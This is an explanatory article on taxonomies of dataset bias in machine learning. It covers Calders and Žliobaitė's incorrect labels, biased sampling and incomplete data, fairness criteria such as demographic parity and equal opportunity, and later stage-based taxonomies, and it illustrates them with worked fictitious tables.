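# Taxonomies of Bias in Machine-Learning Datasets

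## What dataset bias means and why its types matter

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the population or standard it should represent, when that difference can put a group of people at a disadvantage. It is a central problem in machine learning because programs learn their rules from recorded examples. If the records understate how well women do a job, a program that learns from them will tend to understate it too. Fairness researchers have drawn up taxonomies that sort these biases into types. An early one, by Toon Calders and Indrė Žliobaitė (2013), separates wrong labels, skewed samples and missing attributes. The types matter because a remedy that works for one may do nothing for another, or may do harm.

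### The training table and the prediction task

Much of the research concerns data in the form of a table. Each row is one example, usually a person. Gu and Oelke (2019), in *Understanding Bias in Machine Learning*, take the case of a company that wants a program to sort job applications. The columns that describe an applicant, such as qualifications, university or age, are the features. One further column, the label, holds the answer that the program should learn to give, here the decision that a recruiter made in the past. A few invented rows might look like this:

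| Years of experience (feature) | Test score (feature) | Sex (protected attribute) | Recruiter's decision (label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 82 | female | reject |
| 5 | 80 | male | invite |
| 1 | 55 | male | reject |
| 8 | 91 | female | invite |

The protected attribute is the characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, that defines the groups between which people want fairness. By convention, X stands for the features, A for the protected attribute and Y for the label, with Y = 1 for the favourable outcome and Y = 0 for the unfavourable one. In most of the theory, A takes only two values, to keep the formulas short.

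Classification is the task of predicting a category from features. A learning algorithm takes the table and produces a model, a function that receives a new person's features (and sometimes the protected attribute) and returns a predicted label, written Ŷ. The algorithm looks for a function that makes few errors on the recorded labels. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes the goal as predicting a true outcome Y, but in the hiring table Y is only what a recruiter decided. The algorithm has no access to whether the applicant would have done the job well. Deleting the column for sex doesn't help much, since, as the paper notes, a model can often predict the protected attribute from the other features.

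### Three senses of "bias"

In statistics, an estimator is a rule for calculating a quantity from a sample, and its bias is the difference between its average result and the true value: bias(θ̂) = E[θ̂] − θ. A scale that always reads two kilograms too high has a bias of two kilograms, while one that errs at random in both directions may have none. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, point out that a biased estimator is sometimes preferable because its results may vary much less from one small sample to the next, making it more reliable in use.

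"Bias" can also describe the data themselves. Gu and Oelke call data biased when the distribution in the sample differs from the distribution in the population. This kind of bias doesn't have to harm any social group. In one of their examples, a programming tool is so new that no past applicant knew it well. A model trained on those applicants then rejects most of today's candidates whose strengths include that tool.

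Bias also has an everyday sense, an unfair disadvantage to a group. *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (Ntoutsi, Fafalios et al., 2020) uses the word in roughly this way, for a decision that leans for or against a person or group, especially in a way people consider unfair.

Danks and London describe all these uses of "bias" as deviation from a standard, with the standard varying between uses. They cite American figures in which women make up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate from the general population, but whether either deviation is unjust depends on a moral standard and on facts beyond these percentages. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, conclude that a statistically biased prediction can be morally unobjectionable and a statistically unbiased one can be unacceptable. Still, Stinson (2022), in *Conceptual Issues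 in Algorithmic Bias*, argues that statistical bias can result in morally important bias. In fairness research, dataset bias is a mismatch between data and a standard that can lead to unfair treatment.

Dataset bias is also distinct from the errors of a bad model. Jones and Glocker (2025) separate the two with a thought experiment in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*. If a model made no errors on its training data, any unfairness it still exhibited would come from the dataset.

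### The reference distribution

If bias is deviation from a standard, anyone who calls a dataset biased needs to say what the standard is. For data, the standard is a reference distribution, meaning the population, real or idealised, that the data should match. Danks and London give the example of a self-driving car that learns only from journeys in Pittsburgh. Its data may be unbiased relative to driving in Pittsburgh, but they are heavily biased relative to driving in the United States as a whole.

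Saying that good data should be representative leaves open what "representative" means. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the word through more than a century of statistics and find no single meaning. One old ideal was a sample that matches its population on every variable at once, so that researchers could reuse it for any question. Chasalow and Levy call this ideal impossible, partly because the sample would also have to match on every combination of variables. A sample can be representative only in certain respects, which somebody has to choose.

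The reference for judging bias can be an ideal rather than an existing population. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) observes that text from Wikipedia or Reddit represents everyday language better than artificial sentences do, but may also contain society's prejudices. Such text may be acceptable when compared with language as people use it, yet biased when compared with language free of prejudice. Danks and London describe a case in which developers might depart from the facts on purpose, by training a system that allocates health care on data that reflect a just distribution, to avoid preserving an unjust one.

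Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, supply a notation that keeps the two distributions apart:

- P(Y, X, A) is the fair distribution of labels, features and protected attribute, which nobody can observe.
- P_D(Y, X, A) is the distribution from which the dataset D actually comes.

In general, P_D(Y, X, A) ≠ P(Y, X, A). This inequality is dataset bias, and the types of bias are different processes that cause it.

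An invented example shows why the process is hard to infer from the data. Suppose that 120 men and 120 women apply for a job, and that 60 in each group deserve it. At one company, the raters are accurate about men but mark down 20 of the 60 deserving women. Its table then has 40 successes among 120 women, a rate of one third. At another company, the raters are accurate about everyone, but 30 of the deserving women never enter the records. Its table has 30 successes among 90 women, which is also one third. The men's rate is one half in both tables. To restore the fair distribution, the first company must correct 20 labels, while the second must find the 30 missing women. An analyst who has only the success rates cannot tell the two companies apart, and the number of rows helps only if the analyst knows how many women there should be.

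Jones and Glocker argue that opposing causal accounts can fit any training dataset equally well, and that a method that is right under one account can be wrong under another. Every way of measuring or removing bias therefore rests on assumptions about how the data arose and on an ethical judgement about which influences on the outcome are unfair. They call this problem "no fair lunch".

### Two engineers

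The best-known illustration of why the type matters is a story that Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, made up for the purpose. An engineer is building a system that detects smiles in photographs, and she notices that it misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She spends a week collecting images of women until the two sexes are equally common in her data, and the system gets better at detecting women's smiles. Her co-worker has a dataset of job candidates with ratings that people assigned to them. His model predicts far fewer women than men to be suitable. Encouraged by her success, he collects many more samples of women, and his model behaves exactly as before. (In the revised version of the paper, Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, replace the smile detector with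 a system for detecting heart attacks and keep the hiring model.)

The smile detector's training data was labeled correctly but underrepresented women. The hiring model's labels were human ratings, used as a stand-in for actual qualification, and they were unfair to women. Each new row of data had the same kind of unfair rating.

In the notation above, a flexible model trained on more and more data approaches P_D(Y | X, A), the chance of a favourable label for people with given features in the process that generated the dataset. For smiles, this is close to the fair P(Y | X, A), so more images move the model towards the right answer. For the job candidates, the two probabilities differ, so more rows only make the model reproduce the raters' judgements more exactly.

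Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, give a more formal account of what extra data can achieve. They split a model's expected error in each group into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available features. Bias, in the estimator sense used here, is how far the model's typical prediction lies from the best one. Variance is how much the predictions change from one training sample to another. The gap in error between two groups can be split into differences in noise, bias and variance. Variance tends to be high for a small group, and more examples reduce it. If the gap comes from noise, more examples don't help, and narrowing it requires new features. Chen and colleagues model a group's error as αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of examples from the group. The first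 term shrinks as n grows, while δ stays constant. In case studies on income, deaths in intensive care and book reviews, they found that collecting data often narrowed the gap between groups without reducing accuracy.

This supports the smile engineer's week of work but doesn't help her co-worker, because all three terms measure error against the recorded label, and Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude historical bias in labels from their scope. By this measure, his model could have equal errors for men and women even if the ratings used as labels were unfair.

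### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

The engineers also noticed different kinds of gap. The hiring model gave women fewer favourable predictions, which is a breach of demographic parity, the requirement that groups receive favourable predictions at equal rates:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The smile detector failed more often on women who were in fact smiling. That is a breach of equal opportunity, the criterion that Hardt and colleagues introduced. It compares only people whose true outcome is the favourable one:

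Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

In lending, for instance, equal opportunity requires that applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. It does not require equal chances for applicants who would default.

Hardt and colleagues prefer their criterion to demographic parity for two reasons, both taken from earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others. First, a lender could satisfy parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each. Second, if the groups repay at different rates, parity rules out even a perfect predictor. Both objections are sound when Y is the true outcome, but much weaker when it is not.

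Suppose a model exactly reproduces the ratings of the company whose raters marked down 20 deserving women. The model satisfies equal opportunity when measured against those ratings, since every man and woman with a good rating receives a good prediction. But it accepts all 60 deserving men and only 40 of the 60 deserving women. Demographic parity reveals a gap, because its formula doesn't use labels and the model accepts one half of the men but one third of the women. However, it doesn't show which 20 women to add. Favier and colleagues warn that changing the wrong people's labels can take the data further from the fair distribution.

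Hardt and colleagues call a test "oblivious" if it uses only the joint distribution of label, protected attribute and prediction, as both criteria do. They prove that no such test can distinguish between certain situations that have different causes and call for different judgements about fairness.

### Before, during and after training

Ntoutsi and colleagues sort methods for reducing unfairness into three types. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for example by altering the labels of selected rows, weighting rows differently according to group, or resampling the groups. In-processing changes the learning algorithm, for example by adding a penalty for unequal treatment to the quantity it minimises, or by making a decision tree account for the protected attribute's effect at each split. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's output without changing the model. For example,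 the method of Hardt and colleagues may apply a different cut-off to the model's score for each group, with cut-offs that depend on the recorded outcomes.

In the hiring model, a developer who sets the cut-offs to equalise opportunity according to unfair ratings builds the unfairness into the correction. The same is true of a training penalty that uses the recorded label. The developer could also collect new data, but what to collect again depends on the type of bias. Suresh and Guttag distinguish selecting people for the dataset from turning a quality of interest into a recorded label. Adding more people changes only the selection, so a developer who does this is assuming that the labels are acceptable. If the ratings are unfair, the developer needs a different way to measure suitability. Suresh and Guttag deliberately offer no checklist that pairs problems with remedies, because they do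 not want to suggest that a general set of solutions exists.

### A forerunner from 1996

Sorting bias by its origin is older than research on fairness in machine learning. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided it into three kinds. Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that predate the system, and it can enter through the prejudices of a designer or of society at large. Technical bias comes from the constraints of the technology. When a travel agent's screen can show only a few flights, for example, the rule that orders them favours some airlines. Emergent bias appears only in use, when knowledge or values change after the design is complete, or when the users differ from those the designers had in mind. Suresh and Guttag link preexisting bias to their own category of historical bias, where data reflect society's prejudices.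 Friedman and Nissenbaum were writing about computer systems of every sort, however, and their division has no separate categories for wrong labels and unrepresentative samples.

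## The three types of Calders and Žliobaitė

Calders and Žliobaitė (2013) separate wrong labels from unrepresentative samples in a taxonomy published in a book on discrimination and privacy. In *Why Unbiased Computational Processes Can Lead to Discriminative Decision Procedures*, they ask how a model can discriminate when nobody intends it to. They assume the developer's only goal is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, and look for the cause in the training data. They invented all their examples because they wanted to study the mechanism rather than report real cases.

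By their definition, a model discriminates if it gives different predictions to two people who differ only in the protected attribute and perhaps in details that don't matter for the task. Without the clause about details, a bank could deny discriminating against a woman by saying it rejected her for wearing a skirt. This definition compares individuals, whereas demographic parity and equal opportunity compare rates between groups.

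### Two assumptions about training data

Calders and Žliobaitė name two assumptions that justify applying a model trained on past cases to new ones. One is that the population will keep the characteristics it had in the past. The other is that the training data represent this population well, as a small copy of it would. The chapter states them in words, but they are easy to write as equations, with P_D again for the distribution of the dataset:

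- P_future(Y, X, A) = P_past(Y, X, A): the future resembles the past.
- P_D(Y, X, A) = P_past(Y, X, A): the data represent the population.

A bank that trains its model during an economic boom may violate the first equation, because car workers who repaid their loans in good times may default in a crisis. "Future" here covers any new setting, so the same problem arises if the bank trains on customers in Brazil and applies the model in Germany.

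The second equation can fail in two ways. A bank may collect data only on people in a major city and then use the model for rural customers, whose jobs and spending habits differ. Or it may collect a representative sample of customers but never ask how stable their incomes are. The model then treats everyone as if their incomes were equally stable, and it loses accuracy for people at either extreme. These failures give the three types:

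| Assumption that fails | Type of bias | Where the fault lies in the table |
|---|---|---|
| The future resembles the past | Incorrect labels | The values in the label column |
| The data represent the population | Biased sampling | The choice of rows |
| The data represent the population | Incomplete data | Missing columns |

The derivation is looser than the table suggests. Calders and Žliobaitė call the two assumptions together the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") setting, meaning that every row, old or new, is drawn independently from the same distribution. A missing column doesn't violate this. The bank that forgot to ask about income stability has a representative sample, and it will lack the same information about new customers. Its model may be the best anyone could build from the available features. Incomplete data therefore belong with what Chen and colleagues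 call noise, the error that remains however many rows the developer collects.

### Subjective and objective labels

An analyst has to know where the labels came from to tell which type is present. Calders and Žliobaitė call a label objective if assigning it required no interpretation, so observers could not disagree about it. Their examples are whether a customer repaid a loan, whether a suspect carried a concealed weapon and whether a driver failed an alcohol test. A label is subjective if it records a judgement, such as whether to give a customer a loan, detain a suspect or consider a candidate suitable for a job.

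Calders and Žliobaitė claim that only subjective labels can be incorrect because of biased decisions in the past. Suppose that the police search one ethnic group far more often than another. The people in the records are then a skewed selection, but each entry is still right about whether the person had a gun. But if a university used to turn away qualified women, some of the labels in its admissions data are wrong by today's standards.

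If the claim is right, an analyst who knows that the labels are objective can rule out unfair raters, whereas the success rates alone could not distinguish the company with unfair raters from the company with missing women. Later work on label bias disputes how many records are objective. The claim also concerns only errors that come from prejudice, and an objective label can be unsuitable for another reason, as one of the chapter's examples shows.

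### Incorrect labels

An employment bureau wants a program that suggests jobs to unemployed people. It trains a model on former applicants who found work, linking their education and interests to the jobs they obtained. If companies used to deny women seats on their boards, the model learns that board members are men and doesn't suggest such posts to women.

Calders and Žliobaitė classify this as a failure of the first assumption because the labels describe past decisions accurately but no longer suit the task. That reasoning holds only if the future is fairer than the past. If companies keep excluding women from their boards, the future will resemble the past, and the model will predict their decisions well. The labels are incorrect relative to the decisions companies ought to make, which Favier and colleagues represent as the fair distribution P, not relative to a forecast of what companies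 will do. Calders and Žliobaitė come close to acknowledging this when they warn, separately from the two assumptions, that a model trained on prejudiced data will probably make prejudiced decisions.

Labels can also be incorrect without a prejudiced judge. In the other example, a bank wants to make special offers to wealthy customers but doesn't know everyone's income, so it trains a model to predict high income from demographic features. Men tend to earn more in the historical data, so the model leads the bank to withhold the offer from women. But equality laws and programmes have been narrowing the pay gap. Calders and Žliobaitė cite figures showing that American women earned 59 cents for every dollar men earned in 1979 and 81 cents in 2009. They expect the link between gender and income to weaken or disappear, so removing gender's influence from the model would make it both fairer and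 more accurate.

Official statistics support the trend up to 2009 but show little progress since. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Women's-to-men's earnings ratio by age, 2009* (2010) reports that the median weekly earnings of women working full time were 62.3% of men's in 1979 and 80.2% in 2009. By 2025, the figure had reached only 82.1%, according to the Bureau's *Median weekly earnings were $1,204 in 2025* (2026). A model trained on data from 1979 would greatly exaggerate today's gap, but one trained on data from 2009 would get it roughly right, so removing gender's influence from the second model might not make it more accurate.

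Income is also an objective label by the chapter's definition, and the old records of it are correct. The single type "incorrect labels" therefore covers both prejudiced decisions and accurate records that have gone out of date. The bank can solve its problem by collecting recent incomes, but more recent ratings do not help a company whose raters mark women down.

The chapter further blurs the incorrect labels type by defining "sample selection bias" under that heading, just before the example of the employment bureau. This bias occurs when researchers' data leave out certain kinds of people as well as certain facts about people. The definition comes from the National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), an American report on how to detect discrimination with statistics, where it describes the second of two main problems. The first is omitted variables bias, which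 arises when a statistical model leaves out a characteristic that affects the outcome and is linked to race. In the 2013 taxonomy, omitted variables are incomplete data and sample selection is biased sampling, so neither belongs under incorrect labels.

The misplaced definition does fit the employment bureau in one respect. The bureau has records only of people who found jobs, so a woman whom a board rejected appears in them under some other job or not at all, rather than as a board member with the wrong label. The National Research Council describes how the same discrimination can distort both the decisions and the sample. If a firm discriminates in hiring, fewer members of the minority apply, and those who do tend to have strengths that the researcher can't see, such as a good manner in interviews. A study of the applicants will then underestimate the discrimination.

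### Biased sampling

In the chapter's example of biased sampling, the police try to reduce car accidents by checking more drivers for alcohol. They target young drivers, who cause more accidents, and stop people over 40 only when they have strong reason to suspect they have been drinking. An analyst then trains a model on the results to find out who is likely to drive drunk. The model may rate women over 40 as especially dangerous.

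Calders and Žliobaitė give no figures, but some invented ones make the mechanism clear. Suppose that the police stop 1,000 young drivers at random and find that 50 are drunk. In the same area 2,000 women over 40 are driving, of whom 10 are drunk. The police stop only 20 of these women, all of whom were swerving, and catch all 10 who are drunk. The recorded rate is 5% for young drivers and 50% for older women, whereas the true rate for older women is 0.5%:

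P(drunk | woman over 40, checked) = 10/20 = 0.5

P(drunk | woman over 40) = 10/2,000 = 0.005

Every breath test was correct. The error comes from treating the women the police checked as typical of all women over 40.

The recorded rate of drunkenness among the older women is wrong because their chance of entering the data depended on being drunk. If the police had stopped 20 of them at random, the rate would have been right on average, though imprecise. Copying the 20 rows a hundred times would bring the group to its proper number, 2,000, but half of the women would still be recorded as drunk. The chapter describes this type of bias as the over- or underrepresentation of groups, but underrepresentation means that a group has too few members in the data, whatever their outcomes. Here, inclusion depends on both group and outcome, which is outcome-dependent selection.

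Selection can also begin before anyone records an outcome. A mortgage lender may advertise only in certain neighbourhoods, or give some people better advice before they apply. Its database of applicants then doesn't represent the people who might have wanted a loan. The chapter mentions medical studies that include only people with certain symptoms, and telephone surveys that reach only people on a purchased list. In such cases the analyst may not know how people were selected, which is part of why Calders and Žliobaitė consider sampling bias hard to solve.

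### Incomplete data

The third type has the most detailed example. An insurance company wants to predict which new customers are likely to have accidents. It knows their gender, their age and the horsepower of their cars. It doesn't know how they drive, because finding out would be expensive and would invade their privacy. The chapter supplies a table of eight fictitious drivers:

| Driver | Gender | Age | Horsepower | Driving style (hidden from the company) | High risk? |
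|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | male | 30 | high | aggressive | yes |
| 2 | male | 35 | low | aggressive | no |
| 3 | female | 24 | medium | calm | no |
| 4 | female | 18 | medium | aggressive | yes |
| 5 | male | 65 | high | calm | no |
| 6 | male | 54 | low | aggressive | yes |
| 7 | female | 21 | low | calm | no |
| 8 | female | 29 | medium | calm | no |

Two of the four men are high-risk, compared with one of the four women, so men appear twice as risky to a company that can't see driving style. Driving style predicts risk much better, since three of the four aggressive drivers are high-risk and none of the four calm ones are.

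The risk of each gender can be split according to driving style:

P(high risk | man) = P(aggressive | man) × P(high risk | aggressive man) + P(calm | man) × P(high risk | calm man) = 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2

P(high risk | woman) = 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0 = 1/4

The men's higher risk comes entirely from the first factor, the share of each gender that drives aggressively. Among aggressive drivers, the only woman and two of the three men are high-risk. No calm driver is high-risk. Gender is a proxy feature here because it predicts accidents only through its correlation with driving style.

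Because of this substitution, a calm man will pay a higher premium than an aggressive woman of the same age with the same car. Economists call this statistical discrimination, in which a rational decision-maker without prejudice judges people by the average of their group. Calders and Žliobaitė note that anti-discrimination law may still forbid it. They add that a model without the relevant attribute will always give too much weight to another one, perhaps the colour of the car or the city where the driver lives. This is a legal problem when the other attribute is gender or religion, but not when it is horsepower.

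The example soon became real for insurers in the European Union. *Risk based pricing* (2018), an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, explains that a court case brought by the organisation Test Achats led to a ban on gender as a risk factor in insurance pricing from 21 December 2012. Until then, young men paid more for car insurance than young women because on average they made more and larger claims.

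A later study of real drivers found a similar pattern with a different hidden attribute. In *Telematics and Gender Discrimination*, Ayuso, Guillén and Pérez Marín (2016) used data from telematics devices, which record how people use their cars. Gender had a significant effect on how long drivers went before their first crash, but the effect was no longer significant once the researchers added the average distance driven per day. They attribute much of the difference in accident risk to men driving more often, and conclude that insurers with enough information about driving habits don't need to discriminate by gender. The non-significant result doesn't prove that gender has no effect, but it does show that a recorded column can account for most of the difference that gender had explained.

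### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

Deleting the column for gender would accomplish nothing in the insurance table. Every woman in the table is under 30 and every man is 30 or older, so a model can use age to divide the drivers into exactly the same two groups. (For the same reason, the table can't support the chapter's remark that young men are the riskiest drivers. It contains no young men.)

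Calders and Žliobaitė make the point with another fictitious table, of decisions about loans:

| Customer | Ethnicity | Work experience (years) | Postal code | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | European | 12 | 1212 | yes |
| 2 | Asian | 2 | 1010 | no |
| 3 | European | 5 | 1221 | yes |
| 4 | Asian | 10 | 1011 | no |
| 5 | European | 10 | 1200 | yes |
| 6 | Asian | 5 | 1001 | no |
| 7 | European | 12 | 1212 | yes |
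| 8 | Asian | 2 | 1010 | no |

Without the ethnicity column, a model can still reproduce all eight decisions by learning to approve everyone whose postal code begins with 12 and reject everyone else. Customers 4 and 5 have both worked for ten years, yet only the European customer gets a loan. The chapter calls the two identical apart from ethnicity, but they also live in different postal districts, so the description is accurate only if the district is irrelevant to the loan.

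Deleting the postal code as well may not be a good solution, because the bank would also lose information about property prices, which a mortgage lender has good reason to consider. Only work experience would remain, and no rule based on it can match more than six of the eight decisions. The two customers with five years of experience received opposite decisions, as did the two with ten.

Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, shows that deletion can also distort the features that remain. In an invented society, employers set monthly salaries by this rule:

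salary = 1,000 + 100 × years of education − 500 × immigrant

Here "immigrant" is 1 for immigrants and 0 for natives. An analyst who has data on ten people leaves out the immigrant column and fits a straight line to salary and education. The result is:

salary = 602 + 128 × years of education

The analyst's formula gives 128 for each year of education, although employers pay 100. In these data immigrants have less education on average (4 years against 6.6), so the formula mistakes part of the penalty for being an immigrant for a penalty for lacking education. Statisticians can calculate the size of the mistake. If s is the protected attribute, β its true effect and x the feature that remains, the coefficient of x is wrong by

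Δ = β × Cov(x, s) / Var(x)

Cov(x, s) measures how x and s vary together, and Var(x) measures how much x varies. In the example, Δ is about 28. Collecting data on more people doesn't remove it, and it disappears only if the protected attribute has no effect on salary or no relation to education.

Žliobaitė writes that deleting ethnicity is likely to amplify discrimination, but her figures support a weaker conclusion. Natives in the data earn 760 more than immigrants on average, and the formula without ethnicity predicts a gap of about 333. Education alone would justify a gap of 260, so deleting ethnicity removes most of the discrimination, and the formula attributes the rest to education.

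Žliobaitė instead proposes training the model with the protected attribute, then replacing that term with the same constant for everyone. This restores the correct 100 per year of education. The constant is 0 if natives were paid correctly and −500 if immigrants were, and she suggests an average of the two, weighted by group size. The method requires developers to collect data on ethnicity, and she reports that lawyers strictly oppose using such data in models.

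The method also requires knowing that prejudice accounts for the whole 500. The National Research Council warns that the coefficient for race in this kind of regression combines discrimination with the effects of any relevant characteristic the researcher didn't record. If employers had paid more for fluency in the local language and the data didn't record it, part of the 500 would reflect fluency. A developer who deleted the term would then be treating incomplete data as if the labels were incorrect.

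### Why separate models fail

Another simple idea is to train one model on men and another on women, so that neither can use gender. Calders and Žliobaitė test it on eight fictitious applicants to a university:

| Applicant | Gender | Test score | Level | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | male | 82 | A | yes |
| 2 | female | 85 | A | yes |
| 3 | male | 75 | B | yes |
| 4 | female | 75 | B | no |
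| 5 | male | 65 | A | no |
| 6 | female | 62 | A | no |
| 7 | male | 91 | B | yes |
| 8 | female | 81 | B | yes |

The model for women learns to admit those who score at least 80, and the model for men learns to admit those who score above 70. The separate models thus preserve the university's double standard exactly. Applicants 3 and 4 have the same score and level, but the models admit the man and reject the woman.

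In this table, deleting gender would work better than using separate models. Neither score nor level reveals gender, so a single model has to treat applicants 3 and 4 alike and will disagree with one of the recorded decisions. Deletion fails when another feature carries the same information as the protected attribute. Unfair labels make separate models fail whether or not such a feature exists. An analyst who measured only accuracy would prefer the separate models, because they match all eight decisions.

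### Remedies without types

Calders and Žliobaitė then turn to methods that might succeed. Four of them correct the data in pre-processing:

1. change some of the labels;
2. duplicate or delete rows;
3. add synthetic rows;
4. transform the data into a new representation.

The alternative is in-processing, with constraints on training that depend on the kind of model.

The chapter doesn't say which remedy suits which of the three types of bias. Some pairings seem natural, such as changing labels when they are incorrect and duplicating rows when a group is too small. But the drink-driving example shows that duplication can fail even for biased sampling, and none of the four corrections can recover a missing column, such as who drives aggressively in the insurance company's data. The chapter mentions Kamiran and Calders's earlier methods of relabelling and reweighing data but doesn't discuss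 when each one is appropriate.

The chapter ends with two open problems that are not apparent in its small tables. Its definition of discrimination requires pairs of people who are alike in every relevant respect. Such pairs are easy to construct in a table with eight rows but rarely occur in real data with many columns, so researchers need a defensible measure of how similar two people are. They also need a way to separate the acceptable information in a feature from the unacceptable. For example, a postal code indicates both property prices and ethnicity.

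### Žliobaitė's restatement

Žliobaitė returned to the types in the position paper that contains the salary example. She wrote it in 2015 as a grant proposal, which was not funded, then updated it in 2016 and published it in 2017. It says that discrimination arises when the training data are incorrect, incomplete in feature space (missing columns) or incomplete in instance space (missing rows). This is tidier than the 2013 version, which applied "incomplete" only to columns. But it fits the example of the women over 40 less well, because their recorded rate was wrong due to who was present as well as who was absent.

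The position paper also treats change over time as a separate case. In 2013 the narrowing pay gap was an example of incorrect labels. An early passage of the position paper treats change as a form of bad sampling, in which the representation of groups shifts. A later passage lists "evolving data" as a further case beside the other three. Separate treatment makes sense because time can alter the labels, the mix of people or the relation between a feature and the outcome.

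Žliobaitė adds a cause outside the data. Learning algorithms usually maximise overall accuracy and ignore how errors fall on different groups. She suspects that biased or unrepresentative data cause harm in combination with this goal, and that a better goal would limit large errors in one direction within any subgroup. The paper describes only plans to test these ideas, using synthetic data in which a researcher can set the size of each bias and the amount of missing information in advance.

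## Taxonomies by stage of development, long catalogues and official standards

Žliobaitė suspects that bias comes partly from learning algorithms, not only from training data. Other researchers have sorted biases by the stage at which they enter a system, from the definition of its task to its use. Their taxonomies include faults in modelling and use as well as faults in data.

### Data mining and employment law

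Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, ask how American law would treat an employer whose software discriminates without anyone intending it. They summarised the argument in advance in the *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), which they prepared for the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work. Their subject is data mining, the search for patterns in past records that can guide or automate later decisions. They go through it in four steps:

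1. defining the problem;
2. learning by example;
3. granularity, or the level of detail in the data;
4. proxies.

To define the problem, an employer has to turn the vague idea of a good employee into something measurable. Reasonable people will disagree about the definition, and some definitions will exclude more members of a protected group than others. Calders and Žliobaitė start after this choice, when the dataset already has a label column.

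Learning by example covers two of their types, incorrect labels and biased sampling. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges, a program that learns from those decisions will do the same. The examples may also be a skewed sample, perhaps because the employer recruited in only some communities. Barocas and Selbst describe a further effect of small numbers. If the few older employees who excel at a job have different credentials from the many younger ones who do, the program will probably give the older employees' credentials too little weight.

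Granularity resembles incomplete data, but Barocas and Selbst add an economic reason why the detail is missing. Many employers rely heavily on the reputation of an applicant's university, which may reveal little about job skills. Members of some protected groups graduate from famous universities at lower rates, so these employers overlook more of the able people in those groups. More detailed data would help employers find them, but it costs money to collect, while information about a university's reputation is free.

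The proxy problem can arise even when the data are accurate. Evolv, a company that predicted how soon employees would quit, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. It stopped using distance because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, so distance can also indicate race. Other companies continued to use it. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how closely a relevant feature must correlate with a protected group before it becomes worrying. They treat masking, the deliberate use of data mining to hide prejudice, as a separate and smaller concern, because data mining is an expensive way to hide intentional discrimination, which is already hard to prove.

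They then test these problems against Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination in employment. Its doctrine of disparate impact covers neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. American enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of such harm, as Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues explain in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the earlier example, a model that reproduced the records of either company, the one with unfair raters or the one with missing women, would select one third of the women and half of the men. Both models would fail the test because the women's rate would be only two thirds of the men's.

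An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can reply that a less discriminatory alternative exists. For this analysis, Barocas and Selbst regroup their problems into models that are "too good" and models that are "not good enough". Proxies belong to the "too good" group because they reveal a real inequality in how job-related traits are distributed. The law as they described it in 2015 handles "too good" models badly, since an accurate model of a relevant trait is likely to count as valid. Inaccurate models are in theory easier to challenge.

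Unfair labels could still be difficult to challenge in practice. Federal guidelines let an employer validate a selection method by showing that its results correlate with job performance. If the only measure of performance is a supervisor's prejudiced rating, the results of a model that has learned the prejudice will correlate strongly with that rating.

### Five routes to algorithmic bias

Danks and London, who define bias as deviation from a standard, sort it by the route through which the deviation enters. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* lists five:

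- **Training data bias:** the data deviate from the standard, as with the car that learns only from Pittsburgh.
- **Algorithmic focus bias:** the algorithm uses information that it should ignore, or ignores information that it should use.
- **Algorithmic processing bias:** the algorithm itself departs from a standard, for example by using a statistically biased estimator.
- **Transfer context bias:** people use the system outside the setting for which its developers intended it.
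- **Interpretation bias:** a user, or another part of the system, misunderstands the output.

Only training data bias directly concerns the dataset, and it has to cover both wrong labels and skewed samples. The other four types distinguish problems that Calders and Žliobaitė discussed only briefly or not at all.

Because these biases are defined relative to a standard, some are deliberate and desirable. A lender that ignores a legally protected attribute meets a legal standard, but if the attribute helps to predict repayment, the lender's model departs from a statistical standard. Danks and London call this a forced choice between two biases. They also describe an autonomous weapon with a module that stops it from firing near a protected historical site. The module biases the weapon's decisions in the statistical sense, but for a good moral reason. Identifying a type of bias in this taxonomy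 therefore doesn't show that anything is wrong.

How a bias is classified can also depend on what the developers intended. A self-driving car trained on American roads will perform badly in the United Kingdom, where people drive on the left. This is transfer context bias if the developers intended the car only for the United States, and training data bias if they intended it for the whole world. The natural response is to keep the car out of Britain in the first case and to collect British data in the second.

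Interpretation bias can occur even when people use a system in an appropriate setting. Danks and London imagine a monitoring system that gives each person a "surveillance value". The number might represent uncertainty about who the person is, the probability that the person is doing something suspicious now, or the person's resemblance to past offenders. Software that uses this value to direct cameras could make serious errors if it treats the value as one of these measures when the developers intended another.

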